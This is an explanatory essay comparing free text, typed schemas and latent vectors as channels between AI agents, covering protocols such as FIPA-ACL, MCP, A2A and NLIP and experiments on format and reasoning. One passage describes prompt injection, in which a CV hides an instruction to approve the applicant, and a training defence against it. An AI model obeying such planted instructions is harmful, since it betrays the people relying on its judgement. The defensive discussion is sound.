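# Natural language and structured protocols as channels between AI agents

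## How AI agents pass messages to one another

An AI agent is a program in which a language model decides what to do next. Developers often run several agents together, each with its own job, and the agents must send one another requests, answers and questions. They can write these in ordinary prose or as structured messages with fields that a program checks. In some experimental systems, software instead copies numbers from inside one model into another. The choice of channel affects what the agents can say, what a person supervising them can learn, how much could be hidden in a message, and which limits ordinary software can impose.

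### Agents and how they delegate

A language model on its own continues text. Given "the cat sat on the", it will almost certainly add "mat", an example from the programmer Simon Willison's *How coding agents work*. An agent also needs software around the model, which developers call a harness. The harness supplies a goal and a list of tools, such as a web search or a company's payment system. When the model writes a request for a tool, the harness runs the tool, appends the result to the text and calls the model again. In *I think "agent" may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, Willison (2025) summarises this as "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal", where LLM stands for large language model. *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (Sander, Gidey and colleagues, 2026) breaks the loop into steps. The agent receives a task as text, thinks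 by writing out a plan, acts through its tools and observes the outcome, after which it may plan again.

Larger tasks often go to a group of agents with a leader. In the "orchestrator-worker" pattern listed in ByteByteGo's *The Agent Loop*, a manager model delegates parts of the task to specialist models. Other groups have no leader, and their members debate or vote. *Beyond tokens* (Liu, 2026), a survey of communication between agents, describes a typical group in which a planner proposes a strategy in text, a critic replies in text, and a coder edits the plan.

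To hand over a subtask, the lead agent writes a description of it, and the harness starts the specialist with that description as input. The specialist runs its own loop, and its final answer returns to the lead much as a tool's result would. The specialist usually receives only what the lead wrote, so if the lead leaves out a spending limit, the specialist cannot take it into account.

### One stream of tokens

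Before a model can process a message, software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each token with its number in a fixed vocabulary. In OpenAI's (2025) guide to the message format of its gpt-oss models, the sentence "2 + 2 = 4." becomes eight numbers: 17, 659, 220, 17, 314, 220, 19, 13. The markers around the sentence are also represented by numbered tokens. Token 200008 marks where a message's content begins, and token 200002 marks where the model has finished its answer.

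A model receives all its input as one sequence of tokens, the context window. *Breaking the Illusion of Identity in LLM Tooling* (2026) describes it as a fixed-capacity buffer that holds configuration files, notes from earlier sessions and the conversation so far, and to which the harness appends the result of each tool call. Messages from other agents enter the same buffer.

Language models read and write structured data as text, just as they do natural language. Anthropic's *Define tools* explains that when a developer gives Claude a set of tools, the company's software writes the tool definitions into the prompt that the model reads. *SchemaFill* (2026), a paper on speeding up tool calls, describes a call from the model as a series of tokens in which tool names, field names, values and punctuation alternate. The surrounding software acts on the call only when the series is complete. Because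 the model treats any notation as text, *Notation Matters* (2026) could replace JSON, the most common notation for labelled data, with two more compact notations in the tool definitions, calls and results.

Any guarantee about a message's form therefore has to come from outside the model. OpenAI states that describing the required format in the prompt influences what the model writes but does not ensure that it complies. To ensure compliance, the developer can either enforce a grammar during generation, so that the software rules out tokens that would break the format at each step, or have a program check the finished message and reject it if the format is wrong.

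The single stream also exposes a model to prompt injection, in which the model follows, as an instruction, text that it was meant to treat as data. A database engine can keep commands and data apart, so that a customer's name never runs as a command, whatever characters it contains, but a language model has no such partition. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, says that inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'". In one of the article's examples, a recruitment system asks a model to score job applications. An applicant hides an instruction in a CV telling the system to approve it, and the model may follow it.

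Training can teach a model part of the distinction it lacks between instructions and data. Shbita, Hind and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON*, reserved six special tokens that ordinary content cannot spell out, and used them to wrap instructions and data in labelled blocks. They then trained two small IBM models to carry out only the instruction that a separate "execution" block points to. On two sets of injection attacks, success rates fell from 53–100% to 0.02–5.6%. But the models still process the labelled blocks in the same way as all other text, so the training gave them only a strong learned tendency, which still failed a few times in a hundred on the harder test.

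### The vocabulary

*Free text* is a message in ordinary language with no fixed form. A *schema* is a machine-checkable description of the fields a message must have and the values each may take. For example, a small schema for a weather tool in Anthropic's documentation has a required field, "location", which can hold any string, and an optional field, "unit", which must be "celsius" or "fahrenheit". A *typed message* is one that must fit a schema or be rejected. A request with the unit "kelvin" would fail the check, but one with the location "yesterday" would pass, because the checker tests only that the location is a string, not that it names a place.

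A *protocol* governs a whole exchange by specifying who may send which messages and in what order. A payment protocol might require the recipient of a request to accept, refuse or ask a question, and might let only the original sender cancel. Such protocols are older than language models. In KQML, from the early 1990s, software agents labelled their messages with operations such as "ask" and "tell". A protocol does not have to prescribe typed messages, so two agents that take turns writing prose while a third judges between them are also following one.

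Most messages have two layers. The *envelope* is the addressing and control data around a message, and the *payload* is the content it carries. OpenAI's format splits every message into the content and a header that gives the author's role and sometimes a recipient. How far the receiver can rely on the envelope depends on who writes it. A sender's name written by the harness is as reliable as the harness, but one written by the sending model is more generated text. In OpenAI's format, the model writes the recipient of a tool call into the header.

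A *latent message* consists of internal numerical vectors that pass from one model to another without being converted into words. Some researchers call it neuralese. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026) defines it the same way. Liu distinguishes three main kinds by what the sender transmits. Embeddings are the vectors that represent tokens at a model's input. Hidden states are the outputs of its successive layers. Key-value caches are stored intermediate results that let the receiver continue as if it had read the sender's context itself.

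### One request in three forms

Take a company with two agents. The purchasing agent orders supplies and matches deliveries to invoices. The payments agent can move money. The purchasing agent wants the payments agent to pay invoice 4471, for £1,200, to a supplier named Harlow Paper, and any working day from Monday 14 to Friday 18 December 2026 will suit. In free text, the request might take sixty words:

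> Please pay Harlow Paper £1,200 for invoice 4471 on any working day from Monday 14 to Friday 18 December 2026. The paper arrived last week and the warehouse has checked it against the order, so nothing is outstanding. Treat this as an ordinary payment, but if anything about the invoice looks wrong, ask me before you pay.

As a typed message with six fields, it could look like this:

```json
{
  "action": "pay_invoice",
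  "invoice": 4471,
  "payee": "Harlow Paper",
  "amount": "1200.00 GBP",
  "pay_on": "2026-12-16",
  "priority": "normal"
}
```

The schema behind this message requires all six fields and allows no others. The action must come from a short list of things the payments agent can do, and the payee from the company's list of approved suppliers. The invoice must be a whole number, the amount a sum in pounds and pence, and "pay_on" a single calendar date. The priority must be "low", "normal", "high" or "urgent".

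The typed message omits the reason for paying and the instruction to ask if something looks wrong, because the schema has no field for either. In the paragraph, the purchasing agent lets the payments agent choose the day. The typed message requires a specific date, so the purchasing agent picked Wednesday the 16th, though four other dates would have worked equally well. A schema with separate fields for the earliest and latest dates would have kept the choice open. Some of what a typed message leaves out therefore depends on how the schema was designed.

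The third version puts the paragraph inside a typed envelope:

```json
{
  "from": "purchasing-agent",
  "to": "payments-agent",
  "message_id": "b7-0193",
  "kind": "payment_request",
  "body": "Please pay Harlow Paper £1,200 for invoice 4471. [...]"
}
```

Here "body" holds all sixty words. A program can check that the sender may write to the payments agent and can file the message under payment requests, but it cannot check the amount, because that is somewhere in the prose. Protocols commonly support both text and structured data. Sander and colleagues classified nine protocols for connecting agents to other systems, and all seven that link agents to one another can carry both.

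Printing a latent version here would not be useful. According to Liu, a single hidden state in a current model typically has 4,096 numbers or more, and a reader would learn nothing about Harlow Paper from them.

### Cases near the line

Free text and typed messages are less sharply divided than these versions suggest. Where a message falls between them depends on whether any software rejects messages that break the required format, and on how much variety the format still allows.

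If the company adds a seventh field, "notes", which accepts any string, the message is still typed and still passes or fails a mechanical check. But the new field can hold the whole sixty-word paragraph, or the sentence "the amount above is a mistake, please pay £2,100". Ordinary payment software would read the "amount" field and ignore the note. A payments agent reads both in one stream and has to decide which to act on. In the extreme case, the open field is the entire schema. Sander and colleagues mention agents whose schema accepts a single text input, subject to constraints such as a maximum length. The words "typed" and "free" therefore describe individual fields more accurately than whole messages, and even a typed field can be loose. If "payee" accepted any string instead of a name from the approved list, it could carry the same free text as "notes".

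Controlled English looks like prose but may be typed. An agent could write "PAY invoice 4471 TO Harlow Paper AMOUNT 1200 GBP ON 2026-12-16 PRIORITY normal". If a parser rejects every sentence that departs from this pattern, the sentence is a typed message with six fields. If the agents are only instructed to write in that style, it is free text. *HyLaT* (2026), a paper on mixing text with latent vectors, compares several ways for agents to communicate. One of them, AutoForm, prompts agents to use structured language such as JSON or code. Another, EcoLANG, evolves rules for concise communication and adds them to the agents' instructions. If agents are only prompted to use JSON, even a perfectly formatted message is free text, because nothing prevents them from sending something else.

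Program code is harder to place. The purchasing agent could send a short script:

```python
if invoice(4471).total == 1200:
    pay("Harlow Paper", 1200, between="2026-12-14/2026-12-18")
else:
    ask("purchasing-agent", "Invoice 4471 does not match")
```

A machine can check a script's grammar, as it can with a typed message. But the script also expresses the condition that did not fit in the six fields, and its comments and quoted strings can hold any prose. Checking the grammar reveals little about what the script will do when it runs, and no general procedure can determine that for every possible program. A very small language, in which an agent can only compare two numbers and then pay or ask, behaves like a rich schema. A general-purpose language such as Python is closer to free text for anyone who has to approve the request in advance.

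Free text need not be readable. After a few hundred invoices, the two agents might settle on a private shorthand such as "4471 HP 1.2k wk51 std", where "wk51" means the week of 14 December. The message has no schema, so it counts as free text, although an outsider would have to guess at most of it. It is not latent, because it consists of ordinary tokens that anyone can copy, count and search. If the agents write the convention down and a program starts to enforce it, the shorthand becomes a typed message. At least one existing protocol, Agora, encourages agents to move in this direction. They begin in natural language, agree on a written description of a more efficient format, and can then switch to it.

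### Four measures

The channels can be compared on four measures. *Expressiveness* is the range of things a sender can say through a channel, and the resources needed to say them. *Monitorability* is how well an overseer can tell from the messages what the agents are doing and will do. *Hidden capacity* is the most information, in bits, that a message could carry beyond its open meaning. *Enforceable permissions* are the limits on a request that ordinary software can impose by checking the message, without relying on a model's judgement.

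## What frameworks and protocols fix and what they leave to free text

Developers usually adopt a framework (a library for building agents) or a published protocol instead of inventing a message format for each new pair of agents. That choice determines which parts of a message a program can check and which parts only a model can read. Most current designs define types for the envelope in detail but leave the payload open. Designs from the 1990s also assigned a type to each message's purpose, but the meaning of those types caused problems.

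### Speech acts as types

KQML (Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language) and FIPA-ACL, the agent communication language of the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, date from a time when agents were hand-written programs. Both rest on speech-act theory, the philosophical view that to say something is often to do something, such as ask, promise or warn. Each message opens with a *performative*, a word that names the act. In FIPA-ACL, slightly simplified, the purchasing agent's request might look like this:

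```lisp
(request
  :sender payments-client
  :receiver payments-agent
  :content "((action payments-agent (pay-invoice 4471)))"
  :language fipa-sl
  :ontology company-payments
  :conversation-id invoice-4471)
```

A program can check that a FIPA message's performative, such as "request", is one of the 22 in FIPA's library, and it can use the addressing fields to deliver the message. The content is a string, and how much of it a program can parse depends on the language and ontology fields, which name a notation and a shared vocabulary. Both fields are optional, since FIPA requires only the performative in every message.

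FIPA wanted agents from different companies to use these words alike, so it defined them in a logic of belief. Before agent *i* may inform agent *j* of some proposition φ, this condition must hold:

Bᵢφ ∧ ¬Bᵢ(Bifⱼφ ∨ Uifⱼφ)

The first half requires *i* to believe φ. The second half requires that *i* does not think *j* already has a view on φ, whether a firm belief (Bif) or a leaning one way or the other (Uif). The intended effect is that *j* comes to believe φ. Similarly, the sender of a request must not believe that the receiver already intends to take the requested action. FIPA defined "propose" in terms of "inform", since a proposer tells the receiver that it will intend to act once the receiver wants it to. KQML began with looser definitions, and Yannis Labrou and Tim Finin later gave it a semantics based on beliefs and wants as well.

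Munindar Singh objected in *Agent Communication Languages: Rethinking the Principles* (1998) that nobody can verify such conditions from outside. Suppose the payments agent informs the purchasing agent that it has paid invoice 4471, but the bank shows no payment. An auditor can tell that the statement was false but not whether the agent believed it, and FIPA's condition concerns the belief. To test whether an agent complies with the standard, the two vendors would have to open their programs to each other and agree on which stored data count as beliefs. The objection applies at least as strongly to language models, which have no table of beliefs to inspect.

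Singh and others proposed defining messages by the public commitments they create. A commitment has a debtor, a creditor, a condition and a result. If the payments agent accepts the request, it owes the purchasing agent a payment by 18 December, provided the invoice is in order. Anyone with the message log and the bank statement can then check whether it kept the commitment. The parties must agree beforehand which messages create which commitments, and the result must be something others can observe, such as a payment. The remark that the warehouse has checked the paper is harder to treat as a commitment, although one can read it as making the sender answerable if it proves false.

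Neither language became a general standard for software. *Beyond Message Passing* (Yuan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent protocols, attributes this to hand-built ontologies that were too rigid for open-ended settings. A language model can read a request without a prepared ontology, and the first frameworks built on such models relied heavily on this ability.

### Conversation and shared state

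AutoGen, which Microsoft researchers released in 2023, coordinated agents entirely through conversation. Every agent can receive a message, generate a reply and send it on. In the early versions, a message was little more than a string with a sender, and the framework extracted many of its control signals from the string. When one agent wrote a program, another searched the reply for a code block and ran it. In a group chat, a manager could ask a model to name the next speaker. The standard instructions told an assistant to write "TERMINATE" when it had finished.

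Microsoft rebuilt AutoGen as version 0.4 in January 2025 and gave messages different types. A handoff to another agent became a separate type with a field for the target agent, but the text in messages remained free. Developers could still end a run with a condition that searches messages for a phrase. If the phrase is "TERMINATE", an agent that writes "do not TERMINATE yet" ends the run. Microsoft has since moved on to a successor, Agent Framework, and in April 2026 connected it to version 1.0 of A2A, the delegation protocol described below (Microsoft, 2026).

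LangGraph, from the company LangChain, starts from shared data instead. The developer declares a state, which is a set of named fields, and draws a graph of steps. Each step reads the state and returns changes to it. A step may call a model or run ordinary code, and ordinary code can also choose which step comes next. For the invoice, the state might be:

```python
class PaymentState(TypedDict):
    invoice: int
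    amount_pence: int
    delivery_checked: bool
    messages: Annotated[list, add_messages]
```

A rule in the graph can block the payment step unless "delivery_checked" is true, without a model having to interpret anything. The last field is a list to which each agent appends its messages, usually in prose. LangGraph offers a ready-made state that contains only this list, so a developer can use typed state and still pass only conversation.

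Python also does not enforce the TypedDict annotations in this example when the program runs, so a step could write "probably" into "delivery_checked", and a test that doesn't check the type would treat that string as true. The state is typed in the sense used here only if something rejects the bad value. Developers can declare the state with Pydantic, a validation library, to have LangGraph check inputs at run time, or they can write the checks themselves. MetaGPT has its agents hand over documents with prescribed sections, which are more structured than a chat but less structured than a typed state.

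### Tool calls in the Model Context Protocol

Frameworks like these govern agents inside one developer's system. To connect a model to somebody else's software, most developers now use the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Anthropic published MCP in November 2024 and gave it to the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025. At the time, Anthropic counted more than 10,000 active public MCP servers. The current specification, dated 28 July 2026, is the protocol's largest revision since launch, according to the Model Context Protocol's *2026 07 28 release candidate* (2026).

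Suppose the company puts its payment system behind an MCP server. The purchasing agent's harness requests a list of tools from the server. The server returns a tool named "pay_invoice" with a description and an input schema, which the harness passes to the model. When the model calls the tool, the harness forwards the call and its arguments to the server, which runs the tool. The Model Context Protocol (2026) specification requires all messages between the harness and the server to follow JSON-RPC 2.0, an older convention for calling a function on another computer. A program can therefore check the outer form of every message and match each reply to its request by number.

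MCP is strictest about tool arguments. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) requires every tool to have an input schema and servers to validate all tool inputs. The July revision also lets developers use any keyword of the current JSON Schema standard (Model Context Protocol changelog, 2026). A schema for "pay_invoice" can now make one field depend on another, for instance by requiring an approver's name whenever the priority is "urgent". It still cannot confirm that invoice 4471 is for £1,200, because that requires checking the company's records.

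What the check rules out depends on the schema the developer writes. One of the specification's examples is the tool "execute_sql", whose "query" argument is a string containing a database command. A command that reads one row and a command that deletes a table both fit its schema. For tools that take no arguments, the specification recommends a schema that forbids extra fields, but it also allows one that accepts any object.

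The rest of the exchange contains a good deal of prose. The model chooses a tool by reading its description, which is free text and may contain rules that the schema lacks. For example, the specification suggests that a server use the description to state how long a shopping basket lasts before it expires. The protocol constrains results less than arguments. An output schema is optional, and without one a server can return a paragraph. If there is a schema, the server must return structured data that conform to it, but the specification only advises the client to check them. The server should also send the data as text for older clients, but the output schema does not cover this copy. Errors also combine structured data and prose. A true-or-false field marks that the tool failed, and text such as "must be in the future" gives the reason, which the model reads before it tries again.

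### Delegation in Agent2Agent

Unlike MCP, which treats the other side as a tool, Agent2Agent (A2A) treats it as an agent that keeps its tools, memory and plans private. Google published A2A in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation that June. IBM's rival Agent Communication Protocol merged into it in August. According to *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers (Ghumare, 2026), version 1.0, the first stable one, followed on 12 March 2026, and the project joined MCP in the Agentic AI Foundation on 17 August.

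Google's *A year of open collaboration* (2026) reports that over 100 technology companies support A2A, while the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations* reports adoption by more than 150 organisations. Neither figure measures how many messages the agents exchange or what the messages contain.

An exchange begins with an agent card, a JSON file that an agent usually publishes at a fixed web address. Software can read from it where to send requests, which version and transport to use, and how to authenticate. The card also lists the agent's skills, each with an identifier, a name, a description, tags and optional example prompts, which Ghumare calls "closer to product copy than to documentation". A skill may also name the media types it accepts, such as plain text or JSON, but the A2A specification has no field for a schema of the skill's inputs. A purchasing agent can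 therefore learn from the structured fields that the payments agent accepts JSON, but it has to read the description to find out that a payment needs an invoice number.

The client then sends a message, and the remote agent either answers directly or opens a *task*, a unit of work with its own identifier. A2A defines the progress of tasks in more detail than anything else. A task can be submitted, working, completed, failed, cancelled, rejected, waiting for more input or waiting for authentication, and a ninth value stands for an unknown state. Software can act on these states without a model, for example by alerting a person when a task needs input. If an agent sends a message to a finished task, the server must return an error. Version 1.0 also fixed the order of events in a stream, so an agent can no longer mix a direct reply with updates about a task.

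These states serve some of the same functions as FIPA's performatives. "Rejected" resembles a refusal, and "input required" resembles a question. They are also public, as Singh wanted, because client and server both see them. But they do not amount to commitments. "Submitted" means that the agent has acknowledged the task, and the specification lets it reject the task later if it cannot or will not proceed. "Completed" is the agent's own report. When an agent rejects a task or asks for input, the status can include a message with the reason or the question, but the protocol does not prescribe the message's content.

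A message has three required fields: an identifier, a role and a list of parts. The role shows only whether the message comes from the client or from the agent serving it. Each part holds exactly one of four things: text, the raw bytes of a file, a link to a file, or structured data. Google Cloud's *Part*, the company's own reference page, has the same four. This is a complete and valid message:

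```json
{
  "messageId": "b7-0193",
  "role": "ROLE_USER",
  "parts": [
    { "text": "Please pay Harlow Paper £1,200 for invoice 4471 [...]" }
  ]
}
```

The message passes every check in the data model, although everything about the payment is in prose. The sample client in Ghumare's guide also puts its request in prose, sending a single text part that asks for a route to San Francisco airport without tolls. The payment message combines a request to pay, a report that the paper had arrived and an instruction to ask about problems in one string, whereas FIPA-ACL would have required the sender to label each as some kind of act.

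The purchasing agent could send the six typed fields in a data part instead. A2A lets a data part hold any JSON value, including a string, so it would also accept one with the amount missing or one that contains only a sentence. The core protocol does not define the fields of a payment request, so the payments agent's developer has to supply a schema and reject data that does not fit it. An agent can announce such rules by listing extensions on its card and marking them as required, and a client must then understand and comply with them. A group of companies could use an extension to fix the fields of a payment request.

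### Natural language on the wire

The Natural Language Interaction Protocol (NLIP) uses free text by default, whereas A2A only permits it. Its developers argue that when both ends depend on a fixed data structure, a change at one end breaks the other. If the sender writes plain language, a model at each end can translate between the prose and that end's internal structure.

In NLIP, the invoice request would need three fields: the format ("text"), the subformat ("English") and the content (the sixty words). Two more fields are optional: a message type, which can be any string the parties find useful, and a list of submessages with their own formats, such as JSON, a location or an authentication token. The transmitted message would hardly differ from the A2A message above, but the designers' expectations do. In *The Natural Language Interaction Protocol and Standard for AI Agents*, Xing, Topaloglu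 and colleagues (2026) expect text to be the predominant format.

Verma, Bertino and colleagues (2026), in *Use of Natural Language for Agent Communication*, argue for natural language using the example of a registry of agents. An agent registers by writing "I am running on host hostname on port 1430", and the registrar's model converts the sentence into a URL for storage. Later the registrar's developers replace the URL with separate fields for host, port and protocol. The agents can keep sending the same sentence, because only the registrar's model has to convert it differently. If the agents had registered with a fixed message structure, they would all have to change their software. The paper compares this to older routines for exchanging numbers between computers with different byte orders, in which each machine keeps its own order and converts the numbers it sends or receives.

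A2A's recent history supports the premise that fixed structures are hard to change. According to Ghumare, almost everything in the 2025 guides to A2A is now wrong at the field level. A table from the Agentic AI Foundation lists renamed methods and states, a new location for the agent card and a different way to mark a part's type. Developers can make an agent support both versions, but a client written for version 0.3 gets an error from an agent that supports only 1.0. NLIP also has a fixed envelope, but it is much smaller, so its designers have fewer names to change.

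The argument is weaker when the new format needs information that the sender never gave, because translation cannot recover it. In the registrar example, the agent's sentence does not mention a protocol, so after the upgrade the registrar's model has to guess one or ask. For a registry, a guess may do little harm. Suppose instead that the payments agent starts to record the net price and the tax separately, and the purchasing agent still writes "£1,200". At a tax rate of 20%, that could mean £1,000 plus £200, or £1,200 plus £240. A typed message in the old format would fail the new check and somebody would notice, but a model might just fill in both fields.

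As a safeguard, Verma and colleagues suggest that the receiver translate its internal record back into prose and return it for the sender to confirm. That would probably catch the tax error, but only if the sending model compared the returned prose carefully with its original message, and it would require another message and more translation. Xing and colleagues acknowledge the risk of "semantic drift", the loss of context or domain-specific meanings between the two ends. They recommend structured submessages, labels, references to ontologies and local validation rules. These remedies are sensible, but each brings back some of the prior agreement that NLIP was meant to avoid. Verma and colleagues, too, would have a standards body decide what a registration must contain, such as the host, the port and the owning organisation. NLIP removes the need to agree on names, nesting and notation, but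 the parties still have to agree on the required information, and a model rather than a parser has to check whether it is there.

NLIP is a formal standard. Work on it began in June 2024 in an open-source consortium and moved at the end of that year to Ecma International, the body that standardises JavaScript. Ecma approved the documents on 10 December 2025, according to ServiceNow's *Ecma TC56 NLIP (Natural Language Interaction Protocol)* (2025). The core standard is ECMA-430, and Ecma International's *Natural Language Interaction Protocol* (2026) lists four companions, three for different transports and one for security profiles. By contrast, the paper by Verma and colleagues is an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which has not adopted it.

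There is less evidence that NLIP is being used. Xing and colleagues describe several prototypes, including a 2025 IBM demonstration in which two agents diagnosed and repaired faults in telecoms equipment. They also note that AG2, a framework with over a million downloads in March 2026, added NLIP in April. Those downloads predate the integration, and AG2 downloads wouldn't show how many people use NLIP anyway.

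Speed does not settle the choice between NLIP and A2A either. *The Cost of a Hop* (Sinha, Das and colleagues, 2026) timed NLIP against two A2A libraries in a small pipeline that finds relevant discussions on Reddit. On one machine, the hand-over to the search agent took 8 milliseconds with NLIP, 66 with the standard A2A library and 32 with the other A2A library. Nearly all of the difference came from setting up connections, and when the standard library reused connections, the gap narrowed or closed, depending on the hardware. The whole pipeline, including the language model's work, took 778, 859 and 781 milliseconds respectively. Sinha and Das also helped write the NLIP paper, but the larger limitation is that both protocols carried text, so the experiment compared software libraries and did not test whether prose or typed fields convey meaning more reliably.

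### What the surveys find about meaning

Two surveys from 2026 compare the protocols more widely. Sander and colleagues examined nine protocols, sampled in July 2025, and found a move towards flexible schemas. Seven of the nine allow more than one schema, and two of those seven, Agora and the Agent Network Protocol, let agents negotiate a new format while they run. Privacy safeguards, compliance checks and policy enforcement were largely missing. Sander and colleagues classify each protocol by its intended purpose, so they put MCP among those that exchange only structured data, although actual MCP messages also contain natural-language descriptions, text results and error sentences.

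Yuan and colleagues scored 18 protocols on whether messages arrive, whether both sides share a syntax, and whether both sides understand a message the same way. In their example, a protocol correctly delivers and parses a request to book a flight to Springfield, but the receiver still does not know whether the sender means Illinois or Massachusetts. Most of the protocols did well on transport and schemas. Support for meaning, which the survey divides into clarification, shared context and verification, was sparse. Only a few protocols, such as A2A, Agora and PXP, had relatively explicit provisions for it, and MCP got the lowest mark on all three.

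The scores are the researchers' readings of the specifications, and some look doubtful when checked against the current versions. Yuan and colleagues say A2A's agent cards clearly define each capability's inputs and outputs, but the specification provides only media types and prose. A2A lets an agent pause a task and ask a question, but a model has to notice the ambiguity, and the question and answer may both be free text. MCP probably deserves more than the lowest mark for clarification, because under the July specification a server can answer a call with a request for more input and attach a schema for the reply. The server behind "pay_invoice" could ask whether £1,200 includes tax and accept only yes or no. The server's developer would have to foresee that ambiguity, while an A2A agent could ask about one that nobody had anticipated.

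The general finding still holds after these corrections. When a protocol does not define what a message means, developers define it in prompts, wrapper code and the logic that coordinates the agents. Yuan and colleagues regard this as a hidden burden, because developers have to repeat the work for each new partner. Two companies could pass every check in A2A and still disagree about whether "pay by Friday" means the money must be sent or received by Friday.

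Their remedy is to make more of the meaning checkable. Each operation would specify its preconditions, its guaranteed effects and the evidence it must return, and data would include units and time zones. A payments agent could then report "completed" only with evidence such as a bank reference. That comes close to a public commitment in Singh's sense. It would again require the parties to share a precise vocabulary, in this case for payments, and the shared vocabulary was the hardest part of FIPA-ACL to maintain.

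## What each kind of message can say, and at what cost

A shared vocabulary for payments contains only what its designers thought of. How much this matters depends on what agents need to tell one another and on whether writing in a fixed format makes a model reason worse.

### Two senses of expressiveness

Expressiveness can mean how many distinct things a sender can say in a format, or whether the sender can say something the format's designer did not foresee. A format may do very well on one measure and badly on the other.

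Suppose the company's schema allows 10 actions, 100,000 invoice numbers, 200 suppliers, any amount up to £100,000 in pounds and pence, 365 dates and 4 priorities. Multiplying these gives about 3 × 10¹⁸ possible messages, although most would pair an invoice with the wrong supplier or amount. Sixty words of free text allow vastly more, but many of these would be gibberish, and many others would make the same request in different words.

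Suppose the purchasing agent notices that Harlow Paper's bank details changed yesterday. Fraudsters sometimes pose as a supplier to redirect payments to a new account, so a careful clerk would phone the supplier before paying. None of the 3 × 10¹⁸ structured messages mentions bank details. The purchasing agent could pick the latest date to gain time, or set the priority to "low", but the payments agent would see only an ordinary payment that can wait. In free text, the purchasing agent can add one sentence: "Their bank details changed yesterday, so please check them by phone first."

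The schema's designer can add a required field, "bank_details_changed". The typed message then handles this case better than prose, because the sender cannot omit the field and ordinary software can hold any payment marked true. But the next surprise may be different, such as a supplier going bankrupt. To prepare for unforeseen cases, the designer could add a general action, "hold_for_review", which would stop the payment without explaining why, and an open text field, such as "notes", for the explanation.

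A schema can force a model into a false answer if it provides no way to report that the input doesn't fit. BoundaryML's *structured outputs create false confidence* gives the example of a program that reads receipts and receives a picture of an elephant. If the model has to fill in the fields of a receipt, it can't point out that the picture isn't one, as it could in text.

A schema can also lose information about a subject its designer foresaw. Suppose two agents each hold one secret bit, and the answer to a question is "yes" only if the bits match. If each agent may report only how likely it thinks "yes" is, both report 50%, and no formula can recover the answer from those two numbers. If they send the bits instead, the receiver can tell whether they match. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) makes a similar comparison. In one condition, agents report probabilities, which a formula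 combines. In the other, they choose facts to share, and a relay copies them into messages such as "E017=1". Both kinds of message have a fixed form, but they differ in the fields the designer provides.

### The argument that structure costs capability

The argument against typed messages has three premises:

1. Useful work sometimes requires agents to say things that nobody foresaw.
2. A schema excludes whatever its designer did not foresee.
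3. Making a model write in a required format harms its reasoning.

If all three claims hold, agents limited to typed messages will do worse work than agents that can write prose. The claim about reasoning does not depend on the other two, and would matter even if the schema had a field for everything.

There is good evidence that agents sometimes need to say things that designers did not foresee. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that knew what format a login required for user names but did not tell the agent supervising it. The supervisor did not ask, and the task failed after repeated attempts to log in. Few designers would have thought to include a field for this. Such cases arise constantly in research and programming. A company might pay thousands of invoices without one, though the rare exception may be a fraud.

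A single open text field in a schema lets the sender say anything. An argument against schemas that assumes they exclude unforeseen content therefore works only against messages made up entirely of closed fields. Those messages also give software the most control.

### Experiments on format and reasoning

The dispute over reasoning began with *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024), whose experiments are now dated because they used models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku. The paper tested five models on school maths problems, a puzzle about joining the last letters of several names, and a task of keeping track of objects that people swap. The models answered in plain text, followed instructions to use a format such as JSON, or ran in a "JSON mode" meant to guarantee valid JSON. Accuracy generally fell as the restrictions tightened. On the maths problems, GPT-3.5 Turbo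 scored 76% in plain text, 75% when told only to use JSON, and 49% when told which fields to use. Claude 3 Haiku fell from 87% in plain text to 23% with prescribed fields.

Some of these losses came mainly from field order and parsing errors, rather than from reasoning in a format. On the last-letter puzzle, GPT-3.5 Turbo in JSON mode always wrote the "answer" field before the "reason" field. Models generate text in order, so it answered before doing any reasoning. Claude 3 Haiku's JSON answers to the maths problems had a parsing error rate of 60%, so malformed JSON probably caused much of its drop in score. On classification tasks, such as choosing one of 49 diagnoses, JSON mode often did as well as plain text or better.

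Kurt replied in *Say What You Mean* on behalf of .txt, a company that sells software for structured output, and showed that the prompts for the two conditions differed. One of the JSON prompts told the model "You must use the tool" without naming a tool, mentioning JSON or listing the fields. With better prompts, Llama 3 8B scored 77% on the last-letter puzzle when software enforced the JSON format and 73% when it did not. The other two tasks also showed small gains.

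But Kurt's unenforced condition still asked the model for JSON, so it tested the effect of enforcing a format, not of requesting one. Castillo (2024), in *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, repeated the work with plain-text prompts for the unstructured condition in the maths and last-letter tasks. Kurt's conclusion held for Llama 3 8B. It did not hold for GPT-4o mini on the swapped-objects task, where plain text scored 95% and enforced JSON 90%. When the prompt included three worked examples, the gap widened, with plain text scoring 93% and enforced JSON 66%.

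*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) measured the effects of asking for a format and enforcing it separately. It tested ten models from 2024 and 2025 on maths, science, logic and writing, in JSON and three other formats. All six open-weight models, which anyone can download, lost accuracy on average. In 144 comparisons with plain text on the reasoning tasks, the format significantly lowered accuracy in 72 and raised it in 4. The request alone lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 percentage points, and enforcement lowered it by only 1.6. Enforcement raised the share of valid outputs from 56% to 92% but barely changed accuracy. Most of the harm therefore comes from asking a model to reason and format at the same time.

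The newer closed models in the study did much better. On average, the scores of Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano did not fall when the prompt asked for a format, and they often rose on logic puzzles. But when software enforced XML, an older notation that marks data with tags, GPT-5.4 nano's maths score dropped by 59 points because it filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints". It had no trouble with enforced JSON. Lee and colleagues suspect that its training covered JSON but did not carry over to other notations.

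These results suggest that the loss in performance depends on a model's training and is not inherent in structure. But they come from four small or fast closed models, and nobody in this dispute has tested the leading models of late 2026. Lee and colleagues also warn against applying their results to function calls, where the constraints help determine whether an answer is correct. Constraints often play the same role in typed requests between agents, so the studies offer only indirect evidence about them.

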